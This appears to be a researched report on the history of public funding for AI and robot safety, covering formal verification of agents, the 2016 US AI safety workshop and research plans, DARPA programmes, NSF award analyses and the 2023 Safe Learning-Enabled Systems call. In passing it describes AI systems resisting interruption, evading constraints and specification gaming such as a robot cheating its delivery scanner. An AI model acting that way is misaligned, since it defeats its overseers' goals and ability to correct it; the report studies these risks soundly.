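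To check an agent, the researchers list everything its sensors could report and have the model checker try every combination, so the proof holds whatever information the agent receives. They state any assumptions about the real world separately, and rely on other engineers to analyse the control system that carries out the agent's decisions. Their model checker runs the agent's actual program through all its possible executions, which is slower than checking a model of it but avoids any mismatch between the two.

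One example is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. If it believes it has found a trapped person, it must eventually either believe the person is free or intend to free them. A robot with a broken sensor could meet this requirement and still drive past every survivor, because it would never believe it had found anyone.

The group's next project, Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, ran from 2013 to 2016 and was partly a response to this kind of gap. Its total budget was £1.2 million, of which Liverpool received £378,892, according to the University of Liverpool's *Making robots more trustworthy* (2013). The researchers combined three methods. Formal verification covers all of a robot's choices but greatly simplifies its surroundings. Simulation is more realistic but covers only some situations and leaves out real human behaviour, so the researchers also studied people interacting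 with robots. On the project's website, RoboSafe, they said they wanted to know whether a robot "knowingly or deliberately makes unsafe moves". This meant asking what the robot was trying to do, which the people who paid to verify the Sizewell software had no reason to ask.

### How ethics became something to verify

From 2014 to 2018, EPSRC funded Verifiable Autonomy, a project that brought Fisher's group together with control engineers in Sheffield and roboticists in Bristol. One of its aims, according to the Verifiable Autonomy website, was to investigate "what high-level ethical or legal requirements we actually want to verify". The Bristol team's contribution was to build robots that "can behave ethically", according to UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy*. The ethical and legal requirements arose because a machine that makes its own decisions may sometimes have to break a rule to prevent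 something worse.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a robot that normally has to avoid bumping into people but may block someone's path if they are about to fall into a hole. Before each move, a component called a consequence engine simulates the robot's options and scores the predicted outcomes, for instance 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it chooses as usual. Otherwise it chooses the option least dangerous for the person.

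In an earlier experiment, small physical robots played both the rescuer and the "humans". The rescuer always succeeded when one human was in danger. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the engine so that they could verify it. They gave it four possible actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes, in which the human or the robot falls or collides with something. The model checker covered all 65,536 resulting cases. They proved, for example, that the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action.

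The researchers also tested the engine in a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid, with two humans who might walk towards a hole in the middle. The first human never fell in, but the second had about a 72% probability of doing so. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and the hole blocked its path to the second human whenever that human was in danger. The engine followed its priorities, but an earlier choice that had looked harmless had left it with no good options. It could not predict this because it simulated only one action at a time. The grid was much cruder than the physical experiment, so the 72% is not an estimate of how often real robots would fail.

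The researchers chose the priorities. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield noted that their language assumes somebody has already settled the ethical questions. It ranks humans above robots in every case, so it cannot allow a robot to move slightly too close to a person, even to avoid its own destruction. If a designer ranked the robot above the human, the same method could prove that the engine followed that ranking.

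University of Liverpool's page on Fisher's research lists eight EPSRC-funded projects between 2006 and 2020, and none has "safe", "safety" or "ethics" in its title, so the ethical work is easy to miss in a title search. Work on ethics also continued after the grant ended. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses verification software that began with the 2006 award, and verification was also part of Britain's later Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. In *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, Fisher (2019) divided trustworthiness into at least two parts, reliability and "beneficiality", the latter meaning that the robot is trying to help people rather than harm them. A proof about an agent's intentions can provide evidence of beneficiality, as long as the agent's designers have correctly specified what counts as help.

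## When did funders start to name AI itself as the safety problem?

In 2016 the US government began to treat AI safety as a research subject of its own. Public funders had supported research on safe software, vehicles and robots for decades, but most of those programmes dealt with a particular kind of machine or technique. The White House science office co-hosted a workshop on AI safety in June 2016, and in October a national research plan devoted one of its seven strategies to the subject. The plan also included a short passage on keeping very capable systems aligned with human goals, which officials retained in 2019 and replaced in 2023.

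### Two days in Pittsburgh

In 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) co-hosted a series of public workshops on AI. The one on safety took place at Carnegie Mellon University on 28 June, after a technical meeting there the day before. Carnegie Mellon's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that many technical leaders believed doubts about safety had become the main limit on using AI. The organiser, William Scherlis, wanted engineers to build safety into AI while the technology was still young, but "without too much compromise to functionality and learning capability", as Spice reported in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (2016).

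Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists three speakers from public research funders on 28 June: John Launchbury of DARPA, Reid Simmons of NSF, and Jason Matheny of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Most of the others were academics. Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, spoke at the technical meeting on 27 June. Neither was on the programme the White House co-sponsored.

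One attendee later published notes on both days. The attendee was worried about long-term risks and warned that the notes emphasized them more than the speakers had.

According to these notes, most speakers were concerned with systems already in use or close to it, such as self-driving cars and medical software. Matheny wanted verification, validation, security and control, and invited research proposals from anyone, including for small studies. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), wanted systems that could handle events missing from their models, and suggested running several models in parallel.

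Mallah argued that a small error in one of the values given to an AI system could have very bad results, because the numbers a system optimises do not correspond neatly to what people care about. Amodei described long-term concerns as extreme versions of accident risk. He thought it was too early to work on them directly and that the best preparation was to make current systems safe.

The attendee wrote that the audience was amused when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft raised superintelligence, that nobody asked Mallah a question in the panel after his talk, and that almost everyone refused to take long-term safety seriously. Several speakers seemed more worried that an accident would turn the public against AI, and one official compared such a backlash to Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops. But the attendee had spoken to only about a dozen people outside the groups that work on extreme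 risks, in an audience of 70 to 100, and later admitted not asking any of them directly about the arguments for long-term risk.

Written comments that OSTP collected that summer are firmer evidence, because they are in the respondents' own words. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reprints a selection in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, so it had an interest in comments on that subject. AAAI wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", but reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for research on learning what users value, before serious problems arose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed four topics that were ready for funding, including how to stop a system from resisting interruptions that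 would reduce its reward. MIRI itself asked for work on objectives that capture what a system's operators intend.

These respondents disagreed more about what a very capable system would be like than about whether to fund safety research. AAAI thought losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine, so safety research should start with existing safety engineering. Andrew Critch of MIRI expected a powerful system to find clever ways around its constraints. If that is right, a list of known hazards isn't enough, and researchers have to attack their own designs, as computer security specialists do.

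### What the national plan asked for

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) published its research plan in October 2016 as a framework for agencies' spending on AI research. That spending came to about $1.1 billion for unclassified work in 2015, according to FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI*.

The fourth strategy was to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. The NSTC began its discussion of this strategy with the four difficulties described earlier, and used the term "goal misspecification" for goals that do not match the programmer's intentions. The footnote to the list cites a March 2015 presentation on the defence department's autonomy research. The idea that a machine might have the wrong goal therefore probably reached the plan through military research as well as the debate about superintelligence.

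Another footnote cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues had posted that June, and a survey of proposed responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. The NSTC's strategy on ethics includes the idea of a separate monitoring program that judges whether each action an AI system takes is legal and ethical. One source it cited for this idea was a 2016 article co-written by Oren Etzioni, who had worked with Weld on the softbot that must not delete files.

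The NSTC divided the safety research into five topics. The first four were making AI systems explain themselves, earning users' trust, checking systems against their specifications and their users' needs, and defending them from attackers. The fifth, "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", got two sentences. The NSTC noted that AI systems might one day rewrite their own software and asked for four kinds of research:

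- **Self-monitoring:** checking that a system still behaves in line with its designers' original goals.
- **Confinement:** preventing the release of a system while people are evaluating it.
- **Value learning:** inferring users' values, goals or intentions.
- **Stable values:** giving a system values that provably survive changes to its own software.

Suppose a haulage company has a scheduling program that can rewrite itself to run faster, and it deletes a slow step that checks whether drivers have rested. Self-monitoring would detect the change, and stable values would prevent it. Confinement would keep the new version away from real drivers until somebody had tested it. With value learning, the program might infer that the company wants rested drivers, even without a written rule.

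Value learning is also useful for much simpler machines. The robot that drops parcels at the first gate has the wrong goal, even though it never edits its own code. NSF's VeHICaL project, which began a month before the plan came out, was already using drivers' behaviour to infer what they wanted, although mainly to predict what they would do. The NSTC treated wrong goals as a current problem but listed the research that addresses them most directly under a long-term heading. Validation would catch some wrong goals, since it checks a system against its users' needs, but an agency looking for near-term projects could easily have overlooked value learning.

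### Little impact on current policy

The NSTC released a companion report on AI policy with the plan. In the passage that MIRI reprinted, the report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It predicted that general AI was at least decades away, and argued that the right policies for the near to medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Officials thought the government could best prepare by tackling the milder dangers that AI already posed to safety, privacy and security, and by funding studies of what later systems might be able to do and how people could handle them.

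The two documents are compatible, since a government can fund research on a risk without regulating it. MIRI called the result "very promising" because the NSTC had acknowledged the debate and recommended the research. The argument that present and future risks need the same work is stronger for some of the plan's topics than for others. A method that stops a parcel robot from cheating its scanner might also help with a more capable system that cheats in a similar way. But testing a brake controller doesn't require confining it, so research on current products was unlikely to produce confinement methods. An agency could follow most of the companion report's advice by funding the first four topics in the safety strategy and ignoring the fifth.

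### The same passage in 2019 and 2023

The long-term passage reappeared word for word in the first update, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019). This is weak evidence of commitment, because officials added new text at the start of each strategy and reprinted most of the original below it. However, the update did correct the authors' names in the footnote on catastrophic risk.

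The new text on safety partly covered the same concerns. The NSTC wanted containment methods that would keep up with AI's capabilities, and defined safe objectives in terms of "human designers' goals". It also acknowledged that technical solutions to many safety and security problems "remain elusive". But the new research programmes it listed under this strategy were about attacks on AI systems, not about learning human values. IARPA had announced two of them, SAILS and TrojAI, in December 2018, and DARPA had announced GARD, on resisting deception, in February 2019.

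For the 2023 update, National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan*, officials rewrote the strategy and replaced the passage.

| | 2016 and 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goals | "Goal misspecification", one of four existing difficulties | "Specification gaming", one of several long-term risks |
| Advanced AI | Systems that may rewrite their own software | "Existential risk" from artificial general intelligence |
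| Research requested | Self-monitoring, confinement, value learning and stable values | "Additional research" |

In 2023 the NSTC was more explicit about the danger but less specific about what researchers should do. It also treated wrong goals as a more distant problem. Specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the intended task, is much the same as reward hacking. The parcel robot shows that it does not require advanced AI. The NSTC did ask for ways to measure "goal alignment", but in its discussion of security.

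The 2023 update came out after ChatGPT, so its stronger language is poor evidence of what officials thought in 2022. The 2019 text is the last version from before ChatGPT, and the official research agenda for long-term safety was then still the two sentences from 2016.

### What the agencies paid for

Four programmes that began between 2017 and 2020 show how funders defined the problem in practice.

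| Programme | Research began | Size or length | Problem | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (DARPA) | 2017 | Four years | Users cannot tell why a learned model gives its answers | Not among its stated aims |
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | 2018 | Four years | Nobody can guarantee the safety of machines that learn | Not among its stated aims |
| Fairness in AI (NSF and Amazon) | 2019 | Up to $20 million | AI systems may treat people unfairly | Only in the sense that fairness is a human value |
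| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (UK) | 2020 | £33 million | People need good reasons to trust machines that act with little supervision | Not a research theme of its own |

DARPA formulated Explainable AI in 2015, before the workshop and the plan, so neither can have prompted it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) presented the problem as questions a user might ask a machine, such as "Why did you do that?" and "How do I correct an error?" The program aimed to make models understandable without losing much accuracy. Some teams developed the models and ways of presenting explanations, while another drew on psychology to work out how to evaluate the explanations. The evaluations measured whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, 2019).

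Explanations can reveal a wrong goal. If the parcel robot explained that it had dropped a parcel at the gate because the scanner there would record a delivery, its owner would know the reward needed changing, but would still have to work out a better one. A convincing explanation could also make people trust a bad system, which is presumably why DARPA wanted users to trust AI "appropriately". The official reason for the programme was practical, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) describes machines' inability to explain themselves as a limit on their effectiveness.

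Assured Autonomy was much closer to older research on cyber-physical systems. DARPA (2017) announced the program on 16 August 2017. Its manager, Sandeep Neema, listed such systems among his research interests (DARPA, *Dr. Sandeep Neema*). The problem was that existing assurance methods assumed a machine would stop learning once it was in use (DARPA, *Assured Autonomy*). Testing was not a practical alternative. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, cited an estimate that testing a self-driving car adequately could take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

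Neema's answer was to keep checking the evidence while the machine was running:

1. Before deployment, engineers verify and simulate the system and record the conditions under which each result holds. Neema called these results "conditional evidence".
2. During operation, monitors check whether the conditions still hold, for instance whether the camera images still resemble the training data. Other components enforce hard safety limits.
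3. Software updates the assurance case, the structured argument that the system is safe, as the evidence changes.

For example, engineers may have shown that an unmanned ship recognises other vessels in clear daylight. When fog comes in, the monitor detects that the images have changed, so those results no longer apply and confidence in the ship's safety falls. The ship can then slow down or call for help.

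Another of Neema's examples was an unmanned ship. It would first learn to recognise other vessels and predict whether they would follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. Later it would use reinforcement learning to work out the tactics of a vessel trying to escape, and follow it. His illustrative targets for the end of the programme included cutting physical trials by a factor of 1,000, from the usual 10,000–100,000 to 10–100. The monitoring was to use no more than 10% of the system's resources. He did not give a total budget.

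The operator of such a ship gives it the goal of following the other vessel, and the assurance case covers whether it does so without breaking the collision rules. Assured Autonomy therefore dealt with two of the difficulties in the 2016 plan, complex environments and emergent behaviour, but not with goals that differ from what people intended. DARPA (2020) still described the central problem as the lack of a mathematical framework to guarantee the correctness of machine learning.

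The two civilian programmes reflected a broader view of what people want from AI. NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness, including bias, transparency, explainability and accountability. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the goal was to contribute to "trustworthy AI systems that are readily accepted and deployed". Fairness is a human value, but a fair system can be very different from an aligned one. For example, a hiring program that prefers people who resemble past employees may do exactly what the employer intended and still be unfair to other applicants.

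UKRI's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme had a central hub and several research groups, called nodes, whose themes included verifiability, security, resilience, trust, responsibility, and governance and regulation. Questions about values could fit under responsibility or governance, but no node had value alignment as its theme.

### How "trustworthy" came to include safety

In the 2016 plan, the NSTC discussed trust mainly as a matter between a machine and its operator. It said people tend to trust systems that are transparent, credible, auditable and reliable, and that let the user regain control. It covered fairness and privacy in a separate strategy on ethics.

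By 2019 the National Science and Technology Council was using "trustworthy" in its new introductions to both the ethics and safety strategies. In the ethics introduction, it described a growing realisation that AI systems must be trustworthy, and cited OECD and G7 efforts to increase public trust and adoption. It titled the safety introduction "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems". In Europe, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI the same year, with seven requirements that included technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency and fairness. In 2023 the National Science and Technology Council made continued US leadership in trustworthy AI an aim of the whole plan.

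In the 2016 companion report, officials had already made a technical case for grouping these topics. People who work on fairness or safety try to prevent unintended behaviour, and both groups need evidence that failures are unlikely. Testing whether a system recognises people with different skin tones can serve both purposes, since a car that fails to detect some pedestrians is unfair as well as dangerous. There is also a practical reason to study accuracy and privacy together, because a hospital cannot use a diagnostic program that is accurate but leaks patients' records.

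But the requirements can conflict. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged in 2023 that designers may have to trade off equity, fairness, privacy and autonomy, and that some mathematical definitions of bias lead to conflicting recommendations. Suppose a clinic uses a program to predict which patients will miss appointments. It serves two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will miss theirs.

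| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will miss their appointment | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged by the program | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 of the 50 who will attend | 4 of the 80 who will attend |

The program seems fair by two standards. In both groups, 80% of its flags are correct, and it finds 80% of the people who will miss their appointments. But someone in the first group who would have attended has a 20% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 5% in the second group. When two groups miss appointments at different rates, a program that flags anyone wrongly cannot equalise all three rates unless it finds none of the people it is looking for. Calling a program "trustworthy" does not settle which rates the clinic should equalise, or how much privacy or safety it should give up for fairness.

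Making a system trustworthy is also different from making people trust it. NSF and Amazon wanted systems that people would readily accept, and DARPA wanted soldiers to be able to rely on AI. Good evidence of safety promotes both acceptance and reliance, but a reassuring interface might too, and it would cost much less to build.

Because the term is so broad, funders and applicants can also choose its easier parts. A funder can support a large programme on trustworthy AI without paying for any work on AI systems with the wrong goals, and a researcher can answer a call for trustworthy systems with a project on privacy alone. Both may be good uses of public money. But a count of awards for "trustworthy AI" would include them alongside projects on preventing collisions, and it could rise even if funders were spending less on safety.

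## Did the money follow the words before 2023?

US officials gave AI safety its own strategy in the national research plan of October 2016 and kept it in 2019. If money had followed, safety's share of AI research awards should have grown over the next few years. The most direct evidence, a study of NSF awards, shows no growth, but its sample was so small that it could have missed a doubling. Larger tallies of public spending on AI do not count safety separately.

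### What 500 abstracts showed

In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, studied awards from NSF's computing directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Every award predates ChatGPT, because fiscal year 2022 ended in September 2022. FAS analysts searched NSF's database for "computer vision" and for four other terms and their abbreviations: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "natural language processing" and "reinforcement learning".

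The search returned about 1,000 awards a year. Many had little to do with AI, because the analysts preferred including irrelevant awards to missing relevant ones. They picked 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and discarded those not about AI. They then sorted the rest by main aim: improving AI's capabilities, applying AI in another field, or one of four kinds of "trustworthy AI" research. The results show each category's share of the money awarded.

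| Main aim | Share of AI funding | Trend, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | None visible |
| Interpretability | About 2% | None visible |
| Fairness | About 2% | None visible |
| Privacy | From 0.1% to about 5% (summary), or from under 1% to over 6% (body) | Rising, especially around 2020 |
| All four | About 10–15% | None visible |

Counting projects with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim raised the total to about 18%. The robustness and safety category covered research on how systems fail and on systems that stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. No category covered systems with the wrong goal. A project to stop the parcel robot from cheating its scanner might have counted as safety or as capabilities, so the 6% is not an estimate of spending on alignment.

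The figures also don't quite fit together. Robustness, interpretability and fairness add up to about 10%. With privacy included, the total should have risen from about 10% in 2018 to 15% or 16% in 2022, unless something else fell. But FAS saw no trend in the total and no fall in the other three. The most likely explanation is that the yearly figures varied enough to hide a change of that size.

Researchers probably proposed most of this work in general competitions rather than in response to special calls. FAS put funding for NSF's programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI, including the newer Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, at about $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million for AI. That is about 2.5%, far below this research's overall share of 10–15%.

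### How large a change could the sample miss?

FAS did not state in its article how many of each year's 100 awards were about AI. If 60 were, and 6 of those were mainly about trustworthy AI, the share in the sample would be 10%. Another random sample could have given a different share, and the 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's formula, would run from about 5% to 20%.

Other counts do little to narrow down the figure of 60. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports about 500 new AI projects across NSF in fiscal 2023. If the computing directorate had funded all of them, and as many in earlier years, about 50 of each 100 awards would have been about AI. Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023), in *Spurring Science*, counted 8,800 NSF grants for AI between January 2017 and May 2023, or nearly 1,400 a year, more than FAS's search returned in total. The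 exact number matters little, because the interval is about 4% to 21% with 50 AI awards and about 5% to 18% with 90.

Using all five years makes a change easier to detect, but a standard trend test would still have caught a steady rise in the true share from 10% to 20% only about 40% of the time. Analysts would have had to read about 270 abstracts a year to raise that to 80%. The average over the whole period is more reliable. If 36 of 300 AI awards were mainly about trustworthy AI, the share is 12%, with a confidence interval of about 9% to 16%. FAS therefore had good grounds for its rough estimate of the average share, but much weaker grounds for saying there were "no dramatic shifts".

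The growth in privacy research is also based on few awards. With 60 AI awards of equal size, 6% is about four awards. A change from none to four between two years could easily be due to chance, although FAS's finding that the growth began around 2020 makes a real increase more plausible.

These calculations count every award equally, whereas FAS measured money, and award sizes differ enormously. In May 2023, after the study period, NSF announced a $20 million institute for trustworthy AI (TRAILS's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023)). If a sample had 60 AI awards of $500,000 each, and 6 were for trustworthy AI, trustworthy AI's share of the money would be 10%. If one of those 6 were a $20 million institute instead, the share would be 45%.

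Weighting by money widens the interval even without such an extreme case. If the standard deviation of award sizes equals their average, 60 awards provide about as much information as 30 awards of equal size, and the interval becomes roughly 3% to 26%.

### Safety research outside the search

FAS searched for AI terms, so it could find safety research only where the database record contained one of them. The terms did not include "robot", "autonomous", "cyber-physical", "formal verification" or "neural network". The search would have missed a project to prove that a car's brakes respond in time unless its record also mentioned, say, machine learning.

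FAS left a large area unexamined. Varlioglu and colleagues had 18,290 abstracts from NSF's computing directorate for 2016 to 2024, or about 2,030 a year, so FAS's search returned only about half of the directorate's awards. FAS did not cover NSF's engineering directorate, which also funds cyber-physical systems and robotics.

A search for a single term can miss many related awards. In *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things*, Börner, Scrivner and colleagues (2020) found 1,075 NSF awards that contained "artificial intelligence" and were active between 1998 and 2017. They found 3,074 that contained "robotics", but only 146 of these were also in the AI set, so a search for "artificial intelligence" alone would have missed 95% of the robotics awards. FAS's longer list of terms would have missed fewer.

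NSF's budget gives a rough estimate of how this changes the result. According to NSF's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD)*, the agency spent $235 million on AI in fiscal 2019 and another $195 million on three neighbouring categories: networked physical systems, robotics and autonomous systems, and software quality. FAS's 6% for robustness and safety can serve as the safety share of the AI money. For the other categories, a reasonable starting point is 5%, the share of early cyber-physical project titles containing "safety".

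| Fiscal 2019 | NSF spending | Assumed safety share | Implied safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $235 million | 6% | $14 million |
| Three neighbouring categories | $195 million | 5% | $10 million |
| Together | $430 million | 5.5% | $24 million |

On these assumptions, a study confined to AI would capture about 60% of the money for safe automated systems. If the share in the neighbouring categories were 2%, the study would capture nearly 80%, and if it were 10%, a little over 40%. The size of the gap is a guess, but limiting the search to AI clearly understates the amount spent on safety. It affects safety's share of the total much less, because a wider search also adds other research.

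Researchers who move into AI could shift the trend either way. A verification researcher who moves from pacemakers to neural networks, as Kwiatkowska did in Europe, starts to appear in searches for AI. This looks like new spending on AI safety even if the researcher's budget stays the same. But when a traffic engineer starts using machine learning to predict congestion, that project adds to the AI total and lowers safety's share of it.

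Estimates of funding are much lower under a narrower definition of AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts grants for interpretability at roughly $1 million. Applying FAS's 2% figure for interpretability to NSF's 2019 AI spending gives nearly $5 million from one agency in one year. The post also concludes that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy only around 2023, which might not hold if older research on robustness and verification counted as AI safety.

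### Large totals with no figure for safety

Three larger tallies show how much AI research public funders supported, and none of them isolates safety.

| Funder | Period | How analysts identified AI | AI awards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF (Börner and colleagues) | Active in 1998–2017 | The words "artificial intelligence" | 1,075 | About $494 million |
| US federal agencies (Schoeberl and Dohmen) | January 2017 to May 2023 | Automatic classification by subject | 19,459 | About 8% of all grant funding |
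| ERC | 2007–2022 | Keyword search followed by checks | 1,048 | Just over €2 billion |

Schoeberl and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted AI grants in a commercial database of 235,692 competitive grants. They used the database's category "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing", which has no subdivision for safety. The number of AI grants stayed at about 3,200 a year, or 8–9% of all grants. They wrote that more research was needed on which AI topics each agency was funding.

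The ERC came closest to having figures for safety funding. ERC's *Foresight* (2023) describes how staff built an early version of its list of AI projects by searching the titles, abstracts and keywords of 14,829 projects, which produced about 1,453 possible matches. They added some projects that colleagues knew about, checked abstracts and reports, and ended up with 1,046. They could have marked the safety projects during those checks, but the published list groups projects by how they use AI. ERA Portal Austria's *New report highlights ERC funding on AI research* (2024) lists 238 projects on health and 219 on the green transition. An ERC (2026) analysis looked again at the health projects, worth €450 million, and discussed how such research could help make medical AI safe. The €450 million covers all the health projects, though, and most of that research may have nothing to do with making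 AI safer.

US budget categories are also hard to follow over time. In 2008, NSF had no budget line for AI, but it had one for high-confidence software and systems, which NITRD estimated at $56.6 million, about 6% of NSF's spending on computing research. By 2019, AI had its own line and high-confidence systems no longer did. These tables alone don't show whether the older kind of safety research grew, shrank or moved into other categories.

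Officials sometimes mentioned safe AI when discussing very large sums. On 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the director of the White House science office, Arati Prabhakar, wrote to Congress about federal computing research. The administration had requested $9.6 billion, $1.8 billion more than its request the year before. Prabhakar presented the increase as a sign of commitment to "robust, safe, secure, and privacy-preserving machine learning", among other aims. The letter opens NSTC's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022), which divides the money into 12 categories. One is for AI, but none is for AI safety, so Congress could not tell from the categories how much of the increase would go to AI safety.

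### A steady share of a growing field

Funding for trustworthy AI could have grown even if its share of AI funding stayed constant. NSF asked for $425 million for AI in fiscal 2021, up from the $235 million it had spent two years earlier. If trustworthy AI had received 12% both times, its funding would have risen from $28 million to $51 million. Researchers could have found it much easier to get grants while FAS's percentage stayed the same. These amounts are rough because the 2021 figure is a request rather than actual spending, and NITRD cautions that its AI category covers only projects directly focused on AI.

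The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of CSET, estimated that researchers released about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022 (ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*). The annual number more than quadrupled over that period, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research on*. This growth does not contradict FAS's finding, because the ETO count is worldwide and includes papers from companies, and AI research as a whole was also growing.

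Safety made up only 5% of the AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, by ETO's count. That count includes fairness and explainability, so it is closer to FAS's trustworthy AI category than to its narrower safety category. FAS's figure of 10–15% for trustworthy AI would then suggest that NSF was already supporting this research more heavily than the American field as a whole. But the two definitions differ, and the gap between the percentages could partly reflect how analysts classify mixed projects. Toney and Probasco (2023) warned in *Who Cares About Trust?* that most scientific papers deal with trustworthy AI only in part or in one application.

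## How did public funding for AI safety change after 2022?

In February 2023, NSF opened a $20 million programme for research on the safety of systems that learn. Most of the first awards went to projects using methods that public funders had supported for years. Later US awards dealt more directly with language models and with what people want from AI. A newer American programme, AI Forge, emphasises human control of very capable systems, but it had no active projects in August 2026.

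### The call of February 2023

NSF posted its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on 27 February 2023. A learning-enabled system is any system that includes machine learning, such as a parcel robot with a camera. NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two years, on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

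NSF's partners were two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. That was a quarter of the planned $20 million, so at most $15 million was public money.

Open Philanthropy listed its $5 million grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Michael Littman, an NSF division director, described the programme more in engineering terms. GovCIO Media reported that he wanted software developers to adopt the safety culture of civil engineers, who have learned from a long history of failed projects. Anyone adding up the two funders' spending could easily count the $5 million twice, as work on AI risk and as work on trustworthy AI.

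NSF alone chose which proposals to fund. Its partners could observe the reviews and read the proposals, but their employees could not take part in any project. The partners could therefore influence the research mainly through the wording of the call.

### Where the wording came from

NSF combined the vocabulary of control and verification with newer concerns from machine learning. The table lists the closest precedents in earlier public programmes and papers, but these do not prove that NSF borrowed from them.

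| Wording or idea in the 2023 call | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Safety with "high levels of confidence" | The federal heading High Confidence Software and Systems |
| Precise specifications, stated assumptions about the environment, mathematical proof | Formal verification and barrier certificates |
| Monitoring a system after deployment | DARPA's Assured Autonomy |
| "Unknown unknowns" and unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions | Machine-learning research on robustness |
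| "Reverse-engineering" the internal logic of a learned model | Interpretability research |
| "Competently achieving unintended objectives" | Reward hacking |

The last phrase describes well the parcel robot that drops everything at the first gate with a scanner. NSF used the phrase in the introduction as an example of a failure that developers might not notice. Its later list of what safety could mean covered robustness, uncertainty, rare but severe losses, unfamiliar settings and human error, but not wrong goals. The list was not exhaustive, so a project on goals was eligible, but applicants had to make the connection to safety themselves.

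The requirements also suited control engineers. Each proposal needed a precise definition of safety for the whole system, the assumptions under which it would hold, a technique for checking it, and a plan to test that technique. A team working on brakes could define safety as never hitting an obstacle, but a team studying whether a chatbot pursues its users' goals would first have to find a measurable definition of those goals.

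NSF acknowledged that verifying a learned component for every possible input might be impossible. It accepted evidence from systematically generated data instead of proof, if the test conditions were realistic and suitably pessimistic.

### Why better accuracy did not count

NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. Suppose a parcel robot encounters 1,000 pedestrians in dry weather and 50 in snow over a year. Its camera misses 2% of the pedestrians in dry weather and 30% of those in snow, or 35 people in all.

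| Project (invented data) | Missed in dry weather | Missed in snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A more accurate model for dry weather | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| A monitor that keeps the robot indoors when it snows | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The more accurate model would protect ten people, but NSF would have rejected the project as out of scope. The monitor would have been eligible, even though it doesn't improve the camera.

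NSF justified the exclusion by saying that safety requires more than accuracy, efficiency and scale. The exclusion was also practical, because companies already fund work on accuracy to sell products, and almost any machine-learning project could otherwise have claimed to improve safety.

People worried about advanced AI had another reason to welcome the rule. Research that makes AI more capable in general may bring dangerous systems closer, even if it also fixes some faults. The person who announced the call to alignment researchers interpreted the exclusion this way, but NSF did not make that argument in the call.

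Research on defending systems from attackers was also out of scope, which ruled out much of the work on adversarial examples. NSF may have excluded this research because it funds cybersecurity through other programmes.

### The first 11 projects

Later in 2023, NSF announced a first round of 11 projects worth $10.9 million, slightly more than it had planned for the year. Including the philanthropic money, the round was equivalent to less than 1.4% of the more than $800 million NSF spent on AI in fiscal 2023.

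NSF published a short summary of each project, from which it is possible to sort them by main method. Several used more than one.

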